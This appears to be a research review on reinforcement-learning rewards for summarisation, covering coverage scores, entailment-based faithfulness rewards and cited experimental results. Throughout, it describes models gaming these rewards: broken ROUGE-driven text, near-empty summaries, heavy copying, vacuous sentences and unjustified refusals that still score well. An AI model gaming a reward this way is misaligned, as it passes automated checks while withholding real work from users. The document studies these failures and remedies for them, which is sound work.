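*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models on long-form answers with separate reward terms for recalling the facts on a checklist and for being accurate about them. A third term penalises unfaithful claims that go beyond the checklist, which the first two do not address.

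### Topics

Topic matching checks only what a summary is about. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, an LLM extracts short topic labels from each source document and from the summary, and a second model turns each label into a vector. If $M_{ij}$ is the similarity between source label $i$ and summary label $j$, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij} \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i M_{ij}$$

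where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and summary labels. Each source label counts as covered to the extent that some summary label resembles it, and precision applies the same test in the other direction. The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the source documents.

A summary could read, "The article discusses a library closure, roof repairs, storm damage, insurance and a mobile library." If the LLM extracts those five labels from both the article and the summary, coverage and precision are both perfect, but the reader doesn't learn when the library closes or what the repairs cost.

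A summary can also reverse an opinion and still score well on coverage. Suppose reviewers of a pair of headphones complain that the battery dies after two hours, and a summary says they love the battery life. Both texts produce the label "battery life", so the product aspect matches. The precision score doesn't catch the error because it measures whether a topic belongs in the summary, not whether the claim about it is true.

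### An LLM's rating

The simplest scorer is an LLM that reads the source and rates the summary. It could in principle catch every error described so far, but whether it checks for them depends on its instructions. In the evaluation of the topic-guided summariser, GPT-4.1 compared pairs of summaries, with instructions to choose the one that better fits the sources' main themes. Under that instruction, the embellished Harwick summary could easily beat the balanced one, because it includes more of the story and a new café in a reopened library fits the theme.

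### Training on ROUGE

Summarisation researchers were training on ROUGE before they had reward models based on human preferences. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, started from a model that had learned to imitate the reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. At each training step it produced two summaries of an article, one by sampling words at random from its own probabilities and one by always taking the likeliest word. Training minimised

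$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

where $y^s$ is the sampled summary, $\hat y$ the likeliest-word summary and $r$ the ROUGE-L score. When the sample beats its rival, the bracket is negative and training makes the sample more probable. A third model combined this loss with continued imitation.

For 100 articles, five people per article rated the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

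| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst ratings from readers. Its summaries often trailed off into short, broken sentences. Relevance, which a coverage score should measure, also fell. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because of its poor readability.

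One printed example shows how a false statement can score well. The article reports that the racing driver Jenson Button could not start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race of the season. The ROUGE-trained model wrote: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." These words come almost verbatim from the reference summary's sentence about Hamilton, so ROUGE counts them as matches even though they describe the wrong driver. The summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation-trained model's summary and 44.00 for the combined model's.

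The other two summaries also contain false statements, including one that puts Button in Azerbaijan. So the example shows that ROUGE can reward an error, but not that training on ROUGE made errors more common. The raters were not asked about faithfulness.

Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different summariser. Three English speakers rated its summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
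|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| With questions and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| With questions and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The fitted weights came from a regression on earlier human ratings and gave the question scores more influence. The ROUGE-trained model also did worse than the baseline on the question-based scores, so its extra word overlap did not make the article's facts easier to find. Adding questions to the reward raised relevance and avoided most of the damage to readability, but again nobody rated faithfulness.

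ROUGE seems to work better as a reward for newer models. When a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained with ROUGE and a length reward in the 2025 topic-guided study, its topic coverage on news articles rose from 0.513 to 0.533 and its topic precision from 0.622 to 0.670. However, the study included no human ratings of that model's summaries, so it can't rule out a milder version of the old problem.

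### AnswerSumm

The AnswerSumm project summarised replies to questions on internet forums, where a good summary should include several points of view. *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's first version, which used threads from Yahoo! Answers and three rewards. One was ROUGE-L, a proxy for important content. Another was for faithfulness, and used an entailment classifier to estimate how strongly each source sentence supports each summary sentence. This reward was the highest estimate for each summary sentence, averaged over the summary.

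The third reward, semantic area, was meant to capture the range of opinions. A model turns each summary sentence into a vector, a projection reduces the vectors to points on a plane, and the reward is the area these points enclose. Sentences with very different meanings lie far apart, so they enclose a larger area. But the calculation does not compare the sentences with the replies, so an invented opinion can enlarge the area just as a real one can.

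The researchers alternated the rewards, using a different one for each small batch of training examples, instead of adding them together. They took this method from *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), which had found that an entailment reward worked better combined with ROUGE than alone. Alternating avoids having to choose weights, but no single update has to satisfy all the rewards. A batch that rewards area can therefore encourage an unsupported sentence, which only a later batch that rewards entailment can discourage.

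The researchers also trained a model on each reward separately, always with some continued imitation.

| Reward | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 48.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.29 |
| Semantic area | 51.14 |
| Entailment | 56.68 |
| All three, alternating | 51.18 |

The entailment score rose slightly in the second and third rows, but it should have fallen if rewarding coverage encouraged the model to make things up. The area reward worked as intended, raising the average area from 39.7 to 46.5. Perhaps the model could widen the area more easily by drawing on more of the replies than by inventing content.

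This is evidence against the idea that a coverage reward always increases hallucination, but it relies on one classifier, and the human evaluation included neither coverage-only model. In that evaluation, two annotators rated summaries of 50 threads by the imitation-trained model and the model with all three rewards. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model with all three rewards scored significantly higher on faithfulness (4.13 versus 3.72). It also scored slightly higher on including several perspectives (4.57 versus 4.45), but that difference was not statistically significant.

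Even when trained with all three rewards, the model could contradict its source. In one thread, a 14-year-old asks whether her weight is normal, and a reply says that she is not overweight but counts as "at risk for overweight". The model wrote that she was not at risk, an error that a topic matcher would not have detected. Fabbri and colleagues also observed that hallucinations in this kind of text are often plausible answers to the question, unlike the swapped names typical of news summaries.

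The second version, in *AnswerSumm* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), replaced the automatically assembled training summaries with ones that professional linguists wrote for 4,631 threads. It alternated only the entailment and area rewards and added automatically created training examples.

| Summaries | Entailment | Semantic area |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, extra examples | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Imitation, extra examples and both rewards | 0.76 | 0.05 |
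| Written by linguists | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The rewards increased the area and left entailment almost unchanged. The researchers checked 25 of the models' summaries and found them largely consistent with the sources, but also largely copied. In the rewarded model's summaries, 3.9% of the words were new, compared with 21% in the linguists' summaries. The linguists' summaries scored lower than the model's on both rewards, so a model that learned to write more like the linguists could lose reward.

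### The topic-guided summariser

The 2025 topic-guided study used GRPO to train its 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise sets of news articles and to write related-work paragraphs from scientific abstracts. Its topic reward counted twice as much as its length reward, which falls from 1 to 0.37 when a summary is double the target length. In early trials, some summaries had grown to five times the target length.

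In an additional experiment, the researchers rewarded topic coverage or topic precision alone, while keeping the length reward.

| Topic reward | News: coverage | News: precision | Science: coverage | Science: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.543 | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 0.534 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.578 |
| Both | 0.542 | 0.681 | 0.558 | 0.567 |

Precision was about 0.01 lower when the model was trained on coverage alone than when it was rewarded for both coverage and precision. It was still higher than before training, when it was 0.622 for news and 0.480 for science. The model did not add off-topic material to gain coverage, but these scores do not measure whether what it wrote about each topic was true.

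The researchers looked for one form of reward hacking. Two of them read 200 randomly chosen summaries to see whether the model was repeating topic words for their own sake. They found no such pattern and partly credited the length reward, which encourages the model to stop before it starts looping. Finding no cases in 200 suggests a true rate below about 1.5%, so keyword stuffing was probably rare. But a fluent summary with an invented detail would have passed the check, because they were looking only for repetition.

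They also tried a support checker, but it sometimes scored the human-written reference summaries below summaries from an untrained model that closely followed the first paragraph of a source, so they relied on topic coverage and precision instead. Their objection was reasonable, but dropping the checker left the study without any measure of hallucination.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is little direct evidence that training on coverage alone makes summaries less faithful. The topic-guided study used this kind of training but did not measure hallucination. The Yahoo! Answers study measured it with a classifier and found no increase. The ROUGE experiments clearly show reward hacking, but the problems their raters noticed were bad writing and missing content. The case for a link with hallucination rests mainly on the kinds of error the scorers are known to miss.

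There is also a theoretical argument. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, train a summariser to maintain a short running memory for an AI agent. Part of the reward is how much the summary $z$ helps a second model predict a target $Y$, such as the answers to later questions about a scientific paper:

$$\log\frac{q(Y\mid z)}{q(Y)}$$

This is a question-based coverage score in another form. The researchers argue that using it alone encourages hallucination, because many different texts lead to the same prediction and only some of them reflect the source. For example, a model summarising a drug trial could write, before reaching the results, that the drug relieved symptoms, because published trials often report that. Whenever the guess is right, the prediction improves and the reward rises.

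Jeong and colleagues' remedy is a second reward for how much the summary reveals about the text the model has just read. This links the summary to its input but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. In principle, a model that always swapped "March" and "May" would preserve all the information while getting those dates wrong. A second model trained on ordinary summaries would probably give such swaps a low score. Jeong and colleagues report better factual grounding than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the full methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second reward.

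The precision score in *SUMONE* serves a similar purpose, but an invention lowers it only if it finds its way into the reconstructed history.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a 2026 study of content moderation, is a partial counterexample. In it, a model summarises a post, and the reward depends on whether the final moderation decision is correct. The researchers considered adding a faithfulness reward but set its weight to zero, because they found that the accuracy reward and a KL penalty kept the summaries faithful. Unlike most coverage scores, their reward can penalise invented details, because a detail that makes a harmless post look like a violation can lead to a wrong decision.

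## What happens when only faithfulness is rewarded?

A developer who worries about invented details could reward only faithfulness and not coverage. That removes the incentive to embellish, but a model can still raise its score without getting better at summarising. For the Harwick item, it could copy from the source ("A storm in January damaged the roof"), write very little ("The library will close"), write something too vague to be wrong ("The article is about a library") or refuse ("The text does not contain enough information to summarise"). Copied and short sentences can belong in a good summary, and are a problem only when the model writes little else.

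How strongly a faithfulness score favours short summaries depends on how it is calculated. If a checker gives one verdict on the whole summary, every extra statement is another chance to fail. A model that gets each statement right 95% of the time will pass 95% of the time with one statement but only 74% of the time with six. If the score is the share of supported sentences, length alone makes no difference on average, but a model can still raise its score by deleting sentences. The embellished Harwick summary would reach 100% if the model deleted every sentence containing an invention, or if it kept only the first sentence.

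### Summaries of two tokens

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways a learned reward can come to favour bad outputs, and demonstrate each with Sudoku. The model receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and writes the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of whether the result is valid. A program can check any finished grid, so the researchers know exactly how good the outputs are.

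The first cause is systematic labelling error. In a set of one million grids, the researchers labelled 500 invalid ones as valid and made these the only grids that ended in 7. The second is a feature that happens to correlate with good labels. In another dataset, nearly all the invalid grids repeated a number among the last nine, so the classifier could do well by looking for repeats. The third is a gap in the data. Every grid in the last dataset ended in 1, so the classifier never learned how to judge grids with other endings. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with a different ending.

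| Cause | Classifier's accuracy on test data | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Misleading feature | 99.9% | about 7% |
| Gap in the data | 96.5% | under 10% |

In all three cases the average reward rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first case, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. A model trained by imitation on the same mislabelled data got 74.7% of its grids right, so the labelling errors caused most of the harm through the reward.

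Pang and colleagues used a faithfulness classifier to train a summariser for AgreeSum, the task of writing a summary that every article in a cluster supports. The classifier was trained on human faithfulness labels and matched 79% of the labels held back for testing. After the summariser was trained, more than 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long.

The researchers attribute this to a gap in the classifier's training data, in which the shortest summary was seven tokens long. But a better classifier might not have helped because, as they acknowledge, the articles can technically support a near-empty summary. "Library closes" is true to the Harwick item, so it would get full marks on a perfect measure of faithfulness. One remedy they discuss is having people label the model's latest outputs during training. In this case, that would work only if the labellers marked such summaries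 down for saying too little, and they would then no longer be judging faithfulness alone.

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to a model that imitates good summaries, but AgreeSum has few human-written summaries to imitate. The summariser was also small by current standards, at 406 million parameters, and the researchers aimed to show that this kind of failure exists, not to measure how often it happens.

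### An entailment reward for news summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add details that aren't in the source.

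The researchers first trained a model of 11 billion parameters by imitation, then continued with reinforcement learning. For a whole summary $y$ of a source $x$, their reward adds up to

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $P$ is an entailment classifier's estimate that the source supports the summary, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the imitation-trained model. The first term is close to 0 when the classifier is sure of the support, −0.7 when its estimate is 50% and −4.6 when it is 1%. The second term is the KL penalty.

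The weight $\alpha$ sets how far the policy can move. Suppose rewording a summary raises the classifier's estimate from 50% to 95%. Before the penalty cancels the gain, training with $\alpha=0.1$ can make the new version about 320 times as likely as it was at the start. With $\alpha=0.2$, the limit is about 13 times.

For 100 articles, three raters per summary then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the article supported the summary, whether the summary captured what was important (salience), and whether it was concise. They were told to answer "no" for any slight flaw. The table also includes a model trained by imitation on only the training examples that the classifier accepted.

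| Training | Supported (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Salient | Concise | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Imitation, accepted examples only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

Rewarding faithfulness alone improved these summaries on every quality in the table. The raters found far less support than the classifier did, but they agreed that the lightly penalised model was the most faithful. It also beat the BBC's own opening sentences, which scored 23.6% for support and 62.6% for salience.

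The gain in salience is surprising, since the reward doesn't measure importance. One explanation is that the imitation-trained model filled part of its single sentence with invented details, and removing them made the main event easier to see. Another is that raters' answers to one question influenced their answers to others, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiments. A rater who had just found an invented detail might rate salience lower.

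### The details that disappeared

The reward still made the model's summaries less informative. Roit and colleagues followed the more strongly penalised model's summaries of 200 articles through training and picked out 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Sixteen summaries made a different claim about the event, and eight named a different person or thing. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

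One of the omissions is in a summary of a story about a boy's death at a water park. The earlier summary reports two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter, and the later one mentions the arrests but leaves out the reason for them. The boy's age also changes from three to four, so the omission may not be why the verdict changed.

Such omissions do little harm in a one-sentence news summary, where the main event matters most, and the salience ratings suggest that readers did not miss the details. But in a summary of a medical record or a contract, the time, place or reason could be the most important part.

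Relaxing the penalty increased the pressure to say less. In a series of runs with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5, lower values produced shorter summaries that scored higher for support on the classifier and shared fewer words with the BBC's sentences. The penalty therefore partly substituted for a coverage reward, though its results more widely have been mixed.

The effect of rewarding only faithfulness also depended on model size. Roit and colleagues trained models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters with the same settings. The classifier's scores rose for all three, but the smallest model's summaries became half as long as the BBC's. The researchers suggest that a large model can satisfy the reward and still summarise. They also suggest that a large imitation-trained model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective.

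The collapse was avoidable, though. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, was lowered to stabilise training. The small model evaluated on the test set then averaged 17.7 tokens per summary, as many as the largest model.

### Compared with a model trained on preferences

Roit and colleagues also trained on the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, and compared their summaries with those of the earlier team's preference-trained policy.

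| Training | Supported (classifier) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 94.1% | 27.7 |
| Entailment reward | 99.4% | 26.6 |
| Human preferences | 94.6% | 37.1 |

The preference-trained policy wrote summaries a third longer than the imitation-trained model's, with almost the same support from the source. On a second measure, which generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source, the preference-trained policy scored 74.2 and the imitation-trained model 74.3, compared with 77.6 for the model trained with the entailment reward. When the three models summarised news articles without further training, the preference-trained policy again wrote the longest summaries, and the classifier found the least support for them.

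This doesn't show that preference training made the policy less careful. A longer summary contains more claims, and the classifier gives the whole summary a single label. If errors are spread evenly over the text, a support rate of 94.6% at 37 tokens means about 30% fewer errors per token than 94.1% at 28. The policies also started from different language models, nobody rated these summaries by hand, and the same classifier supplied the entailment reward and measured support.

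### How much of a gain is copying?

A trained summariser could also look more faithful just because it copies more of the source's wording. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences move further from that wording.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, separated real gains in faithfulness from those that come from copying. They sorted the training examples by word overlap with the source, divided them into quarters and trained one summariser on each. None of these models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so their scores give a baseline for how much faithfulness copying alone can produce. A method is a real improvement only if it is more faithful than this baseline at the same level of word overlap. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference effective faithfulness.

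The idea was tested on Gigaword, where a model writes a headline for the first sentence of a news article. Three annotators judged each of 200 headlines per model.

| Model | Word overlap | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least overlap | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most overlap | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
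| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Training on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, and a second method trains only on the words that a checker marks as supported. Both seem to beat ordinary training by three or four points, but they also copy more. At the same level of copying, a line between the third and fourth quarters is about half a point above loss truncation and one point above the second method. With 200 headlines per model, differences that small could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain beyond copying. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, training on supported words did better than its copying alone would predict, while loss truncation again did not.

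The last row shows Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one candidate from each of the four quarter models and, from those that a checker accepts, picks the one with the least word overlap. Its headlines were slightly more faithful than those of the model trained on all examples and much less copied, which puts them about 2.5 points above the curve. When the researchers chose headlines using the annotators' judgements instead of a checker, 98% were faithful at a similar word overlap. The models could therefore produce faithful headlines without more copying, and the difficulty was in identifying them.

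The same reasoning roughly applies to the XSum result. With the entailment reward and the lighter penalty, word overlap rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. On the Gigaword curve, six points of overlap in that range correspond to about three points of faithfulness, but the raters' faithfulness figure rose by 29 points. Better faithfulness may also have caused some of the extra overlap, because invented names and places are often words that the source doesn't contain.

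Shortening accounts for more of the improvement. If errors were spread evenly over the summaries, cutting the summaries from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would have raised the raters' figure from 27% to about 35%. The 27 omissions suggest that the model dropped its riskiest details, which would have raised the figure further. But the actual figure was 57%, so the entailment reward probably improved what the model wrote as well as shortening it.

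### Why copying raises the score

A more recent experiment had a worse outcome. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages. This task is close to summarisation, since the answer should contain only relevant information from the passages. The reward $R$ was the share of sentences to which a support checker assigned at least a 50% probability of being supported.

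They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in exact matches with the passages of five words or more, and authored otherwise. Let $\rho$ be the proportion of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. The copied sentences then contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward, and the authored ones contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$. Adding the two and collecting the terms that contain $\rho$ gives

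$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

When the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself, the model can raise its reward by copying more, even if its own sentences become no more reliable. In answers that Qwen3.5-9B wrote before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of the model's own. At those rates, the reward would be 0.85 for an answer with no copied sentences, 0.90 if half were copied and 0.96 if all were.

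The formula also implies that the more a model copies, the less reward it gains from making its own sentences more reliable, because the gain is proportional to $1-\rho$. If a model copies four sentences out of five, making its own sentences ten points more reliable raises the reward by only two points.

Copied sentences also do better when people, rather than a checker, label the errors. In a large set of hand-labelled answers, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The checker also favours authored sentences that closely resemble the source. When Pham and colleagues divided authored sentences into thirds by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages, the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar.

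### Every defence had a way round it

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions with short reference answers. Exact match, a simple measure of coverage, is the share of those reference answers that appear in the model's text. A sentence is vacuous if the checker would accept it given the question but not the passages.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
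|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

With no penalty, copy share (the percentage of words inside exact matches) nearly doubled, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and about four in ten of the correct short answers disappeared. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself, yet the reward was close to its maximum.

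The KL penalty kept the amount of copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and vaguer, and the model refused more than twice as many questions as before training.

The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward in proportion to the copy share, just enough to cancel the advantage of copied sentences. Copying fell by more than two-thirds, but the model refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The average reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have scored most of these refusals as supported. Across all the models and datasets in the study, 47% of the copy-penalised models' refusals were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

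With DPO, the copy share rose to 53.4%. When the researchers used pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, the share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. This is likely because the checker gives higher scores to sentences that stay close to the passages, so the better answer is still closer to them than the worse one, even when both contain about the same amount of exact copying.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO and no penalty, instead copied almost nothing and wrote answers of about eight words, most often "A film was made." or "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was 0.5. A developer who checked only for copying would have considered the model a success.

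### Giving credit to sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. A copied or vacuous sentence gets more credit if the whole answer scores well, and an accurate sentence gets less if the answer also contains an invented claim. Pham and colleagues measured this on answers from untrained models. GRPO would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences more likely, along with 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the accurate, informative ones that the model had written itself. These percentages exclude sentences whose likelihood GRPO would not have changed.

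Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately and puts it through three tests. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the checker would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages do not support it. If it passes all three, its credit depends on the checker's estimate $p$ that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p)=1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\qquad\text{for } p>0.5$$

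The credit is 0 at a probability of 50%, 0.58 at 75%, 0.85 at 90% and 1 at 100%. ASC then standardises the credits across all sentences in all the answers to a question, as GRPO does with the rewards for whole answers, and uses each sentence's standardised credit as the advantage for its words.

Suppose the question is "What is happening to the library in Harwick?" and a group contains only these four sentences, all in one answer:

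| Sentence | Result | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm in January damaged the roof. | copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| Something is happening to the library in Harwick. | vacuous | 0 | −0.58 |
| The library will gain a café. | unsupported | 0 | −0.58 |
| Most of the £220,000 repair bill falls to the insurer. | supported (90%) | 0.85 | +1.73 |

Under the ordinary faithfulness reward, this answer would score 75%, because the source supports three of the four sentences. Training would then make all four sentences more likely or all four less likely, depending on the scores of other answers. With ASC, training encourages only the last sentence. A sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never rewards adding one.

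The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and evaluated them on five datasets, three of which played no part in training. They compared ASC with GRPO and a KL penalty, with the copy penalty, and with a sentence reward that scores each sentence for support but has no tests for copying or vacuity. All of these runs included the same KL penalty. For Qwen3.5-9B, the averages over the five datasets were:

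| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

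With the copy penalty, the model had by far the lowest error rate, but only because it hardly answered anything. ASC reduced errors while the model wrote more. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, it cut the error rate in authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. The model did not copy more, refuse more or write more vacuous sentences than before training in any of the 20 combinations.

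An LLM not used in training judged the errors, and two human annotators confirmed the direction of the result. The annotators checked one authored sentence from each model for each of 250 questions, without knowing which model wrote each one. They found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported after ASC, compared with 33.2% before training.

Each part of the method seems to matter. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose to 33.3%, above its level before training. Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose to 19.1%, and the error rate on one of the unfamiliar datasets doubled. Returning to one advantage for the whole answer increased the error rate on four of the five datasets.

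### What sentence credit leaves out

The answers as a whole improved less than these figures suggest. Two LLM judges chose ASC's answers over the untrained models' 51.0% and 49.1% of the time. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and rated the rest as ties. On the datasets with reference answers, coverage of the references' key points was 45.0% before training and 46.8% with ASC, but 42.0% with the KL penalty and 31.4% with the copy penalty. Training on faithfulness alone therefore reduced coverage, and ASC prevented that loss without adding much.

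The copy test detects only exact matches, so a model could pass it by changing a few words. Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies than before training in 17 of the 20 combinations. This is reassuring for these runs, although longer training might give a model more opportunity to learn to do this. Each rival method had only one training run per model, so small differences between these methods and ASC are unreliable.

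A more serious problem is that ASC discourages justified refusals. Saying that the passages do not contain the answer earns no credit, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly refused. On those questions, the LLM judge usually preferred the refusal, choosing the ASC-trained model's answer in only 32.3% of comparisons.

Nobody has shown that the method works for summaries. The vacuity test needs a question, and a request to summarise an article doesn't contain one. A developer could try the headline instead, but a good summary often repeats the headline. Copying is also less of a fault in some summaries, such as those of contracts, where a lawyer may want the exact wording. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits such cases.

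Sentence credit also does not depend on how important the sentence is. If a model writes in its own words that the Harwick library dates from 1911, and the checker marks this as supported with high confidence, the sentence gets as much credit as one that gives the closing date.

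## Does covering more of the source mean inventing more?

A model that covers more of a source has to make more claims about it, and each claim can be wrong. A given model may therefore be able to gain coverage only by losing faithfulness. Training might still raise both, because it changes the model and could improve how well it reads the source.

### When does an extra sentence pay?

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study. A summary has $n$ sentences, of which the source supports a share $P$, and the source has $K$ key facts. The model can add one more sentence. With probability $p$ the source supports this sentence, which then contributes one new key fact. Otherwise the sentence is an invention and contributes nothing. The expected changes are

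$$\Delta\text{coverage}=\frac{p}{K} \qquad \Delta\text{faithfulness}=\frac{nP+p}{n+1}-P=\frac{p-P}{n+1}$$

The change in coverage is never negative, so a reward for coverage alone favours the sentence even when it is almost certainly false. A reward for faithfulness alone favours it only if $p$ is greater than $P$, which is impossible if every existing sentence is supported. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the sentence pays when

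$$p>\frac{PK}{K+n+1}$$

An invented sentence lowers faithfulness less in a longer summary, so the model can gain by adding sentences that are less likely to be true. If the source has ten key facts and the summary has four supported sentences, adding a fifth raises the expected score only if it is more than 67% likely to be true. With nine supported sentences, this break-even probability falls to 50%. A new key fact adds ten points of coverage in both cases, but an invention lowers faithfulness by 20 points when it is one sentence in five and by only ten when it is one in ten.

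The break-even probability is also lower when the summary already contains errors. If the source supports only three of the four sentences, it falls from 67% to 50%. It rises with the number of key facts in the source. When all four sentences are supported, it is 44% for a short dialogue with four key facts and 75% for a report with fifteen.

The reward in *SUMONE* is a current example of such a sum, although its precision and recall describe a reconstruction of the source, not the summary itself. If its length penalty were five points per sentence, the break-even probability would rise from 67% to 83% for the four-sentence summary and from 50% to 75% for the nine-sentence one, but the penalty would apply equally to true and false sentences.

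### One model, three rewards

A model can usually choose among many sentences, some more likely to be right than others. Suppose it could write ten sentences about the Harwick library, one for each key fact, and their chances of being right were 98%, 96%, 94%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 30%. It starts with the sentence most likely to be right and stops when another would lower its expected reward. The table also shows a better reader, which is half as likely to get each sentence wrong.

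| Model | Reward | Sentences | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Faithfulness | 1 | 98% | 10% |
| Original | Sum | 8 | 84% | 67% |
| Original | Coverage | 10 | 74% | 74% |
| Better reader | Faithfulness | 1 | 99% | 10% |
| Better reader | Sum | 10 | 87% | 87% |
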